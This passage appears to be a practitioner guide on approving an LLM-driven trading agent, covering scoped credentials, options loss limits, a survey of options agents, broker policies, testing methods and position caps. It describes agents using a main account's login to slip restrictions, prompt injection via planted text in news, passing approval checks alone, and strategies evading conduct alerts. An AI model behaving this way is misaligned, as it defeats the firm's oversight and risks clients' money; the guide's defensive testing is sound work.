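The agent's strategy does not need options, so the validator leaves them off too. Options are harder to control than shares because one missing part can turn an order with a small, fixed risk into one with a very large risk.

The agent does not need to withdraw money either. The crypto bot Lobstar Wilde gave away its holdings through a transfer, which no limit on its trades would have prevented. A bad purchase at least leaves the firm with shares it can sell.

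Finally, the agent's login should carry these permissions and no others. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that when an agent uses a customer's password, the bank's systems cannot tell the agent from the customer, so the agent has all of the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own, and leaves no separate record of what it did. The firm should ask its broker for credentials that work only for the agent's account, and only for reading data and sending orders. It should also remove any other credentials from the computer the agent runs on, because an agent that finds the main account's login can use it to get around every restriction on its own login.

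Item 2 of the sample checklist tests these permissions by attempting forbidden actions. The tester should use the agent's own credentials, because a refusal under another login doesn't show that the agent would also be refused.

### A spread that can lose $400 or $9,900

An option gives its buyer the right to trade a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. A standard US contract covers 100 shares. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must trade at the strike if the buyer chooses to, however large the loss.

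Wang and Saxena give the example of a bull put spread, which makes money if a share stays above a certain price. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. It receives $1.00 a share, or $100 per contract, after paying for the second put. If the share price falls below $95, the agent has to buy shares at $100 but can use its own put to sell them at $95. The most it can lose is therefore $5 a share less the $1.00 it received, or $400 per contract.

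Traders call the two puts the legs of the spread, and the put the agent bought is the protective leg. Without it, the agent might have to pay $100 for a worthless share. The loss would be $99 a share, or $9,900 per contract.

| Share price when the options expire | Result with both legs | Result without the protective leg |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
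| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $60 | $400 loss | $3,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The last column assumes that the agent still received only $1.00 a share. An agent that never bought the second put would have saved its cost and so would lose slightly less.

Both positions express the same opinion about the share and produce the same result unless the price ends below $95. A reviewer who checked only the direction of the agent's bet would find nothing wrong with either. This also matters for security, because an attacker who can influence what the agent reads might change the structure of an order without changing its direction. Wang and Saxena argue that the attacker might not need a false statement to do this, so a filter for false or malicious text could have nothing to detect. They therefore recommend checking the order itself.

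A cap on order size is the wrong check because it doesn't limit how much the firm can lose. Suppose the firm applies its $10,000 cap to the premium the agent receives. The agent can then sell 100 option contracts at $1.00 a share. If it sells them as spreads, the firm can lose $40,000. Without the protective legs, the firm can lose $990,000, nearly the whole account.

The firm could instead cap the value of the shares behind the options. This works better for puts, because a $10,000 cap allows only one contract with a $100 strike, and a share price cannot fall below zero. It does not work for calls. If the agent sells one call with a $100 strike for $1.00 a share, without owning the shares, the firm loses $19,900 when the price reaches $300 and $29,900 when it reaches $400.

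A better control calculates the largest possible loss from the legs of the order, and rejects the order if that loss is unlimited or above a set amount. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate it both for the whole order and for each leg alone. The spread's loss is limited to $400 only while the agent holds both legs. If the agent sells the first put but the order to buy the second isn't filled, or if the agent later closes the protective leg first, the firm could lose $9,900.

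Applied strictly, the calculation for each leg would block every call spread, because each spread includes a sold call that has unlimited potential loss on its own. To allow spreads, a firm could require the agent to send both legs as a single order and block any order that would close the protective leg first. One project in Wang and Saxena's survey already sends every spread as a single order. But some brokers send the legs to the market separately, and the researchers list the gap between the two trades as an open problem.

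### The survey of options agents

Few of the options agents now available calculate a maximum loss. For a survey published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University searched GitHub and found 765 projects, which a keyword filter cut to 468. After reading these, they kept 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or can veto decisions about options, or which give a language model the means to do so. Developers had created 198 of the 215 in 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single options-trading competition.

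The researchers then scored 26 systems in detail. These were eight brokers' agent interfaces, two academic systems, all seven eligible open-source projects they found with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen for variety. They rated each system on two scales, one for how much it can do without a person and the other for the riskiest order it can place.

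| Level | Autonomy (A0 to A4) | Systems | Permitted orders (W0 to W4) | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives advice and places no orders | 4 | None; reads data only | 4 |
| 1 | Model can only veto a trade | 2 | Buying options | 1 |
| 2 | Person approves every order | 3 | Spreads with a limited loss | 2 |
| 3 | A check exists, but the agent can pass it alone, it is off by default, or a setting removes it | 7 | Selling options against shares or cash already in the account | 5 |
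| 4 | No check before an order | 10 | Selling uncovered options, with no such backing | 14 |

The 17 systems at the top two levels of autonomy can trade without a mandatory human step. Thirteen of the 26 systems can incur unlimited losses, including six of the eight brokers' interfaces. This count excludes one system that handles uncovered options, because its model can only veto trades.

Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model. The researchers counted mandatory approval as a limit, as well as caps on size, value or loss, so some of the 10 may have no cap. Only four of the 22 calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before the trade. None of the 26 systems authenticates the text it reads or checks its market data against an independent source.

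The detailed findings show why a validator should test a control instead of reading about it. Webull's interface includes code that limits the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the functions that check option orders uses it. A test option order above the limit would have exposed this. At the broker tastytrade, every order needs a token from a trial run, but the agent can obtain and use the token on its own. The two best-protected projects, which had zero and three stars, each enforced eight of the 18 safeguards the researchers looked for. No broker's interface enforced more than three safeguards.

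All these scores come from public documents and code, and the researchers did not attack any running system. They scored the most permissive configuration they could find for each system, so an "unlimited" loss may be possible only for a customer who has the broker's highest level of options approval. They counted undocumented safeguards as missing and safeguards that a user had switched off as present. One person scored the first systems, language models helped to score the rest, and no second person scored them independently. The survey leaves out trading firms' private systems.

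Nine of the projects were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how common a weakness is. The result is similar without them, as 11 of the other 17 systems can reach an unlimited loss. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money in this way, but human managers have. In 2018, after natural gas prices jumped 18%, a fund that had sold uncovered options told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

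### What brokers permit

A broker can prevent the largest losses for every agent on its platform at once, regardless of the agents' code. US brokers already have to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, but they base approval on the customer's experience and finances, which are no guide to the software that will place the orders. Wang and Saxena suggest a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered options. By their count, this would remove the unlimited losses at the six brokers.

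The table below compares four brokers. The Coinbase entry comes from Finder's *What happens to your money* and the Alpaca entry from Wang and Saxena.

| Broker | Where the agent trades | What it can trade | Approval of each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Dedicated account | Shares and options; no borrowing or uncovered options | Optional |
| Coinbase (Coinbase for Agents) | Separate sub-account | Assets the customer permits, within the customer's caps on capital and trade size | Not among the safeguards Finder lists |
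| Alpaca | Account the customer connects | Shares, ETFs, crypto and options; no uncovered options | None for options orders |
| Interactive Brokers (Autonomous Trading) | Separate partition of the customer's account | Shares and options; no borrowing, short selling or penny stocks | None, once the customer has qualified |

Robinhood's dedicated account restricts only the agent's trading. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions, transactions and account numbers in all of the customer's accounts. The separate account would not protect the customer if the agent disclosed this information.

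Robinhood has also expanded the types of orders agents can place. An early version of its *Trading with your agent* limited agents to buying shares and selling shares they already held. Robinhood has since added options, but Wang and Saxena found that its official sources are inconsistent about which options trades agents can make. A support article described agents as only buying options, while the documentation for the order tool also covered spreads and the sale of options backed by shares or cash.

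Even fully backed options can lose a lot. An agent that sells a put with a $100 strike, and sets aside the cash to honour it, may have to spend $10,000 on 100 shares that are by then worth far less. Alpaca rejects uncovered options at every approval level, so a loss like this is roughly the worst that one contract can cause there. The policy protects many people, because 136 of the 215 projects in the survey name Alpaca.

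Wang and Saxena scored an Interactive Brokers service in which the customer approves every order. On 21 October 2026 Interactive Brokers announced Autonomous Trading, which removes that step. Of the four services, it comes closest to the permissions suggested above for the example agent, except that it allows options. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the customer transfers cash into an "AI Partition", and the agent can use only that cash.

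To qualify, customers must first approve at least 10 of the AI's trades over two weeks. This requirement is sensible, but it is a weak check because an AI that gets one order in 20 wrong would still have about a 60% chance of making no errors in 10 trades. Interactive Brokers also plans to let customers take an eligibility test instead, so an agent could start with no record of approved trades.

Cutting off the agent's access does not automatically cancel its open orders, so the customer has to find and cancel them separately. Interactive Brokers warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". This seems to conflict with the restrictions on the partition. The warning may be meant for agents that operate the broker's website as the customer, but its wording is broader.

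### Schwab and JPMorgan restrict outside agents

In October 2026, two of the largest US financial firms said they would block AI agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. He named Meta's Muse and another assistant, Instinct, as examples, according to a CNBC report cited in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," Dimon said on the call, as quoted in Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

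JPMorgan's customers can still share read-only data, such as balances, with outside services. But National Law Review reports that under terms that take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. If an agent gets past the block, the customer is likely to bear the loss.

Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, announced a similar block on 15 October. In an interview quoted in Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he explained that neither Schwab nor the client can control such an agent, and "something could go wrong and who's liable?" He also said that Schwab was blocking major agents 10 to 20 times a week. By 28 October he was describing 30 to 50 attempts a week by a particular agent, Cohen reports. Wurster takes the low numbers as a sign that few clients want to use agents this way. But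 they cover only the agents that Schwab detects, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

On Schwab's earnings call, Wurster said that some clients already traded through language models, and that Schwab controlled how the models connected and did not let them move money. On 12 November the firm announced a pilot in which selected clients can use Anthropic's Claude to prepare, place and manage trades. *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* says this happens "with the client in-the-loop", but does not explain whether the client must approve every order.

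Banks also have a commercial reason, independent of the security argument, to stop agents from moving money. An agent could move a customer's cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to an alternative that pays 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Wells Fargo instead allowed outside agents and changed its terms. Since 24 November, its customers have used agents at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorised.

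## Testing the tool and its controls before approval

Once the validator has decided what the agent may trade, the firm has to test the agent and the software around it before putting real money at risk. It can use six kinds of test.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | How the agent behaves in a crash or a long rally | Whether the agent can forecast, if the model's training data cover the period |
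| Paper trading | How often the agent breaks its limits when the news is new to it | What prices real orders would get |
| Connection test | Whether orders, cancellations and trade reports pass correctly between the firm and its broker | Whether the orders are sensible |
| Stress test | Whether the systems keep up on a very busy day | How the agent would act in a crisis that nobody simulated |
| Faulty and hostile inputs | Whether known faults and planted instructions lead to bad orders | Whether the agent would resist an attack the tester did not think of |
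| Tests of the controls | Whether each control stops the orders it should | Whether the limits are at the right level |

The EU makes some of this compulsory. Its detailed rules for algorithmic trading (RTS 6) require firms to run connection tests (called conformance tests), stress tests and scenario analysis, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Firms must also document their test methods and who authorised each launch, in enough detail for a supervisor to check. ESMA expects more testing for more complex trading. These rules do not bind a firm that trades only in the US, but its validator can still borrow from them.

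### Replaying past data

A replay, or backtest, feeds the agent the prices and news of an earlier period, one day at a time, and records the orders it would have sent. The firm can repeat a replay as often as it likes and can choose a period that includes a crash, which can show a risk manager before launch how the agent might trade in one. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models through three periods in the US market. In the crash of early 2020, the agents sold most of their shares as prices fell and were slow to buy again. On average, shares made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it hit bottom on 23 March. By the end of June, when most of the rebound was over, the average was still only 42%.

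The profit from a replay is much less reliable. The agent sometimes sees news too early. Many replays match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. appears next to that day's 4 p.m. closing price, as if the agent could have read it and traded at that price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained an average of 0.32% per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 order, when headlines were matched by date. It lost about $6.70 on the same order when headlines were shown only after publication and trades were made at the next opening price.

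Language models add another problem, because their training data may include how the test period turned out. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, explain that training data often contain both a news story and later articles about the market's reaction. A model given the story again in a replay may repeat the outcome instead of predicting it. Their example is Kodak, whose shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. For dates after December 2023, when the model's training data end, this kind of recall fell almost to zero.

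Wang measured recall in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by asking it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Luna received no data but named the right direction 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

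Researchers disagree about how much this recall inflates a replay's results. Gao and colleagues found that a model's reading of headlines predicted share returns better for the companies and dates it recalled more strongly. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that the excess returns of standard models fell by more than 15 percentage points outside their training period. But Luna's forecasts did not improve when Wang showed it the companies' real names, even though it could recall what had happened to them. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a validator cannot assume it is small for a particular agent.

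Validators can avoid testing a model on events it remembers by using only dates after its training cutoff, but the developer's stated cutoff may be too early. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thousands of multiple-choice questions about financial facts from different months to find when their scores stopped falling. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's scores did not stop falling until June. Sol recalled 87% of company earnings figures published before the decline began and 31% of those published after it ended. A validator who started a replay test in March would probably have included some months that the model partly knew.

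In early December 2026, a June boundary leaves about five months of clean data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, describe this as a trap, because long replays are misleading and the clean period is too short for reliable conclusions. A sensible compromise is to run two replays. One covers the clean months and gives weak evidence about performance. The other covers a longer period that includes a crash, and the validator uses it only to study behaviour, such as how quickly the agent's positions grow. Hiding company names and dates in the longer replay should reduce the agent's recall of past events but may not remove it.

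The validator should also test the replay software. Wang did this by planting 48 leaks of future information in recorded runs and running a program designed to catch them. The program missed 12 because it checked fixed dates on which the agents did not trade. When Wang moved the checks to trading days, the program caught all 48.

A firm that buys an agent should ask the vendor the same questions about its replays. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested in replays, simulations or live markets. Only 47 of the studies reported explicit transaction costs, and only 50 reported splitting their data between development and testing in time order.

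### Paper trading

Paper trading tests a model on events it cannot have read about, because they have not happened yet. However, simulated trades may produce better results than real ones.

The most important omission for the example agent is slippage, the difference between the expected price of a trade and the actual price. Suppose slippage costs the agent 0.05% of each order. That is $5 on a $10,000 order, so an agent that sends 100 such orders a day loses $500 a day, or $10,500 in a month of 21 trading days. This loss is more than 1% of the account, and a paper account without slippage would show none of it.

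Paper accounts may also leave out funding costs, such as interest on borrowed money or the regular payments that holders of some crypto futures make to one another. They may liquidate positions too late as well. The paper accounts in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) had no slippage or funding costs and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real trading venue would have. An agent that survived a bad week on such an account might have lost its positions on a real one. The example agent cannot borrow, so missing funding costs and late liquidation matter less for it.

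In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four AI trading methods in a replay, on paper and with real money over the same four weeks of August and September 2026. Three of the four did worse with real money than on paper. A method that used the language model Qwen had the largest gap, with a gain of 10.1% on paper and 3.7% with real money. The average difference between the intended price and the actual price was about six times as large with real money as on paper.

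Paper trading results were still closer on average to the live results than the replay results were. Four methods over four weeks in crypto markets are a small sample, and slippage on large US shares is likely to be lower. The firm could subtract a cautious estimate of slippage from its paper results and replace the estimate with measurements once the agent trades real money.

### One good month

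A profitable month proves very little about a trading agent. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a trading agent on Anthropic's Claude and gave it a simulated $100,000 account. After he tuned it, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained about 4.5%. Along the way, the agent's drawdowns (falls from an earlier peak) reached 22%.

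A lead of 2.5 percentage points is small for an account that can fall by 22% within a month. Suppose the gap between the agent's monthly return and the index's has a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is probably a low estimate. An agent with no skill would then beat the index by at least 2.5 points in about 40% of months. Even if the agent had an average advantage of 2.5 points a month, the firm would need about 64 months before that average was twice its standard error, because (2 × 10 ÷ 2.5)² = 64. No firm would run a trial for more than five years, and the model would change long before it ended.

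An agent with less volatile returns would need less time, but still a lot. In Wang's replays, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 points apart on average. After about a year of daily results, a typical run would have needed to beat its benchmark by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and none of the 91 runs did.

Another problem with using Nesler's result as evidence about the agent is that it reflects his judgment as well as the model's. The model kept choosing shares in large, stable companies, and he repeatedly overrode it to make it take more risk. Nesler is not ready to recommend that anyone give the agent real money, and he told the reporter that anybody could make money on options "with dumb luck".

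### How many errors a clean record allows

Paper trading measures errors much better than skill. An error here is an order that breaks a limit or does not match the strategy, such as buying the wrong share. If the agent makes no errors during the whole trial, the risk manager has to decide how much that proves.

Suppose each order has the same probability *p* of being an error, and that one order's result has no effect on the next. The probability that a single order is clean is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* orders in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

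(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean orders, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The example agent could send 300 orders in three days, and a 1% error rate would mean about one bad order a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean orders, or 30 trading days.

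Li and colleagues treated their own perfect score this way when they checked the questions in FinCutBench. Experts approved all 126 questions in a sample, but the researchers reported a range of 97.04% to 100%, so up to about 3% of the questions could be faulty. Their formula is slightly stricter than 3/*n*, which would give 2.4%.

The calculation assumes that the orders are independent, but orders sent on the same day are not. They come from the same version of the model and rely on the same price feed and news. The agent may also read its earlier orders before deciding on the next one, so a misunderstanding at 10 a.m. can affect every order until the close. If the price feed fails one day, perhaps 80 of that day's orders will be wrong. If it works all day, 100 clean orders provide little more evidence about feed failures than one would.

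A cautious risk manager therefore counts days instead of orders. Suppose the agent completes 60 trading days and 6,000 orders without an error.

| What the firm counts | Clean results | Upper bound | What the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 6,000 | 0.05% of orders | One bad order every 20 days |
| Days | 60 | 5% of days | One day in 20 with at least one bad order, and possibly 100 |

Both rows allow for trouble about once a month, but the second allows for much more trouble each time. If all 100 orders on a bad day were wrong and each was for $10,000, the agent would trade $1,000,000 by mistake. The firm should set its starting limits with such a day in mind.

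Counting days is the most cautious approach, since a fault may well affect only some of a day's orders. The true figure probably lies between the two rows, but the firm cannot calculate where, because a trial without errors provides no information about how errors cluster. Researchers handle their data similarly. Wang treats decisions made on the same day as one group when calculating margins of error, and Barton and colleagues also group their statistics by day.

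Days are not fully independent either. Sixty calm summer days give little evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash, and a fault that appears only when companies report earnings might not show up until the next reporting season. If the agent makes an error on one day in 60, the upper bound rises to about 8%. If the firm then changes the agent to fix the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier results came from different software.

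### Connection and stress tests

A connection test checks that the firm's software and the broker's systems interpret each message the same way. The tester sends an order, changes it, cancels it, and compares the broker's record with the firm's own after each step. The tester should also create situations that are rare in normal trading, such as the broker filling only 60 shares of a 200-share order, or the connection failing just after the agent has sent an order. After such a failure, the software should find out whether the broker received the order before sending another. A connection test would also catch the conversion fault that turns a $5,000 purchase into an order for 5,000 shares, but it can't show whether buying the shares was a good idea.

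Stress tests check how systems behave under heavier load. ESMA expects a firm to have reasonable assurance that its systems can handle twice its highest trading volume of the past six months. The test should cover the whole process, from generating the order to post-trade work, as well as the number of messages the systems can handle.

A new agent has no six-month record, so the firm could treat the daily cap of 100 orders as the peak and test with 200. The live system should reject the 101st order, so the tester needs a copy with a higher cap. The order software can probably handle 200 orders. The model is more likely to cause problems, because it may respond slowly when markets are busy, or its provider may limit how many requests the firm can make.

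In paper trading by Yu and colleagues, the average delay between a decision and its execution was about 19 seconds for conventional machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for methods based on language models, and 523 seconds for trading agents. Prices can move a long way in nearly nine minutes on a volatile day, so the stress test should record how old the price data behind each order is when the order reaches the broker.

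The tester also needs to simulate a market under stress, and can change the data so that the model cannot have seen it before. For example, every share the agent holds might open 20% lower, or trading in its largest position might stop for an hour. The agent might fail such a test by trying to exceed a position limit to buy more of a falling share.

### Faulty and hostile inputs

In some of these tests, the tester gives the tool wrong data by freezing the price feed, moving a decimal point, repeating an old headline or attaching one company's news to another. The last fault is hard to notice from returns alone. When Wang gave agents a different company's headlines, their returns did not change by a statistically significant amount. A firm that watched only the agent's profits could run for months with a mislabelled news feed, so it needs a separate check that each headline is matched to the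 right share.

A model may also return text that the order software cannot read. The tester should confirm that the software then sends no order and raises an alert, instead of inferring an order from the text.

To test how the agent handles hostile inputs, the tester plants instructions in the news and web pages it reads and checks whether any of them affects an order. The 3/*n* bound applies here as well, so if the agent ignores 60 planted instructions, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 5%, and only for instructions like those tested. Sixty versions of the same sentence are closer to one test than to 60. A real attacker can also keep trying until something works, so a good result doesn't justify relaxing the limits on what the agent can do.

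### Testing the controls

A trial of the agent may never test its controls. If the agent never tries to send an order above $10,000, the firm won't find out whether the system would reject one. The tester therefore has to send forbidden orders directly, without waiting for the model to try them, as items 11 to 13 of the sample checklist require.

ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls during design and calibration, and again before putting them into use. A firm should retest them after a major change to the algorithm that runs them, an incident that suggests they may not be working, or a major change in market conditions. It should also keep statistics on how often each control stops an order.

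Controls can also hinder legitimate trading, so the validator should measure how much they do. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TradeGauntlet*, using a simulated market with 1,440 sessions for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models did one of two ordinary jobs, either buying a set quantity of an asset or acting as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time. Some sessions had gates, which are pre-trade controls that reject certain orders, and others had a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct in the instructions. Separate software raised an alert if the completed trading matched a suspicious pattern.

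Every alert was for a self-match, in which the model's new order traded against one of its own earlier orders. Self-matches can make a market look more active than it is. They occurred only in the market-making sessions.

| Market-making sessions without gates | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an alert, no reminder | 10 of 30 | 2 of 120 |
| Sessions with an alert, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 1 of 120 |

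With the gates on, there were no alerts, because the gates reject any order that would trade against one of the model's own orders (a self-match). But the gates also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the quantity it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Most of this reduction was unrelated to self-matches. Of the 89 orders the gates rejected, 63 broke a rule against quoting at too many different prices, and 16 were self-matches. Given these figures, a validator might keep the self-match rule and reconsider the limit on the number of prices.

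The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable effect on its fills, but it did not prevent every self-match, so it could not replace the gate. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder. Adding it reduced Haiku's fills by about a fifth, with no detectable reduction in alerts. Because the effect differed between the two models, the firm should test a written instruction on the exact model it plans to use.

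These results come from two models made by one company, and the researchers left out 7% to 8% of the sessions because a model had returned an unreadable reply. The example agent's work is also closer to the buying task than to market making. Neither model caused an alert in the buying task, though the strictest gate reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points.

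Nandi and colleagues also point out that a record with no alerts does not prove that an agent complies with the rules, because a gate can make an alert impossible. Suppose the example firm has a gate that rejects any order that would take the agent's open buy orders in one share above $20,000, and an alert that goes off when they exceed $30,000. As long as the gate works, the alert can never go off, whatever the agent tries to do. To test the alert, the firm would have to turn off the gate in a copy of the system and send orders that should trigger the alert.

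An alert can also fail to trigger because its rules do not cover what the agent is doing. The researchers used a search program to look for strategies that avoid alerts, and it found some that evaded all of the study's conduct rules.

The firm should log every order the agent attempts, including those that never reach the market. With the gates on, Sonnet triggered no alerts, but it still tried to trade against its own orders 16 times. A risk manager who received only the alert count would not know that only the gates had prevented alerts.

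## Calculating the first position and loss limits

The firm should base the agent's first limits on what it can afford to lose, because the tests give no reliable estimate of what the agent will earn. It starts with the loss budget, the total amount it accepts losing during the trial. In the running example this is $10,000, or 1% of the account. The firm has to use judgment to choose this figure, based on how much it can spare and what it hopes to learn. It should do so before the first trade, when nobody has a losing position to defend.

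### From a loss budget to a position cap

The firm next decides how much it can lose on a single company. If it chooses $2,000, a fifth of the budget, one bad company cannot end the trial. It then has to assume how far a share might fall overnight, when a stop-loss order gives no protection. If the firm assumes a fall of 20%, the largest position it can allow is:

$2,000 ÷ 0.20 = $10,000

The agent may hold at most five positions of this size, because five would lose $10,000 if they all fell 20% on the same night. Such a night is unlikely, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987.

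The agent's total holdings can therefore reach $50,000, the budget divided by the assumed fall. Ten positions of $5,000 would add up to the same total and depend less on any one company. Either way, about $950,000 of the account stays in cash, and the firm could keep most of that money out of the agent's account.

If the agent has already lost $3,000 of its $10,000 budget, five full positions could take the total loss to $13,000. To prevent this, the firm can divide the remaining budget each morning by the $2,000 that each position could lose, and round down. With $7,000 left, the agent may hold three positions. Any loss brings the limit below five, so a firm that wants five positions throughout the trial needs a larger budget or smaller positions.

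### Volatile and thinly traded shares

A second cap takes account of how much each share normally moves. A share's daily volatility is the standard deviation of its daily returns. If those returns follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share falls by more than 2.326 times its volatility on about one day in 100. Suppose the firm accepts a loss of $1,000 on one position on such a day. For a share with 2% daily volatility, the cap is:

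$1,000 ÷ (2.326 × 0.02) ≈ $21,500

This is more than twice the overnight cap, and a firm that relied on it alone would take too much risk. A 20% fall would cost $4,300 on a $21,500 position. Such a fall is ten standard deviations for this share and should almost never happen under a normal distribution, but shares do fall that far after bad results. The 99% level also doesn't limit the loss on the one day in a hundred when it is exceeded. With five positions, one of them would have such a day about once a month.

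The volatility cap is more useful for shares that move a lot. It drops below $10,000 when daily volatility exceeds 4.3%, and at 6% it is about $7,200. The firm should calculate the cap in code, because the agents that Barton and colleagues studied did not reduce their leverage when markets became more volatile.

A third cap depends on liquidity, which is how easily people can trade a share without moving its price. Some small companies' shares trade only $400,000 a day. Selling $10,000 of them would be 2.5% of a normal day's trading, and buyers may disappear after bad news. If the firm limits each position to 1% of daily trading, the cap is $4,000. The 1% is a judgement. A firm that trades only the 500 largest US companies can ignore this cap, because it is below $10,000 only for shares that trade less than $1 million a day.

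The smallest of the three caps applies.

| Share | Daily volatility | Daily trading | Overnight cap | Volatility cap | Liquidity cap | Cap that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, steady company | 2% | $500 million | $10,000 | $21,500 | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Large, volatile company | 6% | $50 million | $10,000 | $7,200 | $500,000 | $7,200 |
| Small, thinly traded company | 2% | $400,000 | $10,000 | $21,500 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

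### Limits on activity

An agent can lose money by trading too often, even if it never holds much. Suppose a fault makes it repeatedly buy and then sell $10,000 of the same share, at ten orders a minute. In five minutes it trades $500,000, though its position never exceeds $10,000. If each order costs 0.2% in slippage and the gap between buying and selling prices, the firm loses $1,000.

The five minutes in this example is the time staff need to notice the fault and stop the agent. If they took an hour, the agent would trade $6 million and lose $12,000, more than the whole budget. A daily cap of 100 orders would stop it after ten minutes with a $2,000 loss, even if no one was watching, and a cap of 20 would stop it after two minutes with a $400 loss.

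The 0.2% could be far too low if the orders themselves move the price. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions it built up. Orders of $10,000 should not move the share prices of large companies in this way, but they could move the price of thinly traded shares, which is another reason to exclude them.

Normal trading also uses up the loss budget. If slippage on 100 orders a day costs $500, as estimated earlier, an agent that made no mistakes but had no skill would use up the budget in 20 trading days. At 20 orders a day, slippage would cost $100 a day and the budget would last 100 trading days.

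The firm also needs a daily loss limit, which should be high enough that ordinary price movements rarely trigger it. If the agent holds five $10,000 positions with 2% daily volatility, and all five move together, the standard deviation of their combined daily result is $1,000. A $2,500 limit would then stop the agent on fewer than one day in 100 when nothing is wrong, while a $1,000 limit would stop it on about one day in six. Neither limit can prevent an overnight loss, because the shares fall before the software can act.

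### Adding the test evidence

These caps limit how much a bad order can cost, and the tests give some idea of how often to expect one. After 300 clean orders in paper trading, the error rate could still be 1%, or one bad order a day. If each bad order lost the full $2,000, the budget would be gone in five days.

Most bad orders would cost less. If the agent buys the wrong share at a fair price and someone notices the same day, the firm pays to sell it and bears one day's price movement, typically about $200 on a $10,000 position with 2% daily volatility. The table shows how many trading days the budget would last under different assumptions, excluding ordinary costs.

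| Error rate | Loss per bad order | 100 orders a day | 20 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | 5 days | 25 days |
| 1% | $200 | 50 days | 250 days |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 50 days | 250 days |

Cutting the agent to 20 orders a day makes errors less frequent, so the budget lasts five times as long. A firm that counts clean orders would collect evidence more slowly, because reaching 3,000 would take 150 trading days instead of 30. Starting with 20 makes little difference to a firm that counts clean days. With that limit, item 13 of the sample checklist would test the day's 21st order.

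A limit on orders protects the firm much less on a day when everything goes wrong. Suppose a bad price feed spoils all 100 orders and the agent ends the day with five full positions in the wrong shares. If those shares fall 20% overnight, the firm loses $10,000, plus about $2,000 in trading costs at 0.2% an order. With 20 orders, the total loss would be about $10,400 instead of $12,000. Most of the protection comes from the position caps, since without them the agent could have spent the entire $1,000,000 on the wrong shares.

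### Which assumptions matter most

Item 9 of the checklist requires a signed calculation, which should state each assumption so that the validator can challenge it. The table shows the effect of doubling an assumed figure.

| Result | Assumption | If the assumed figure doubles |
|---|---|---|
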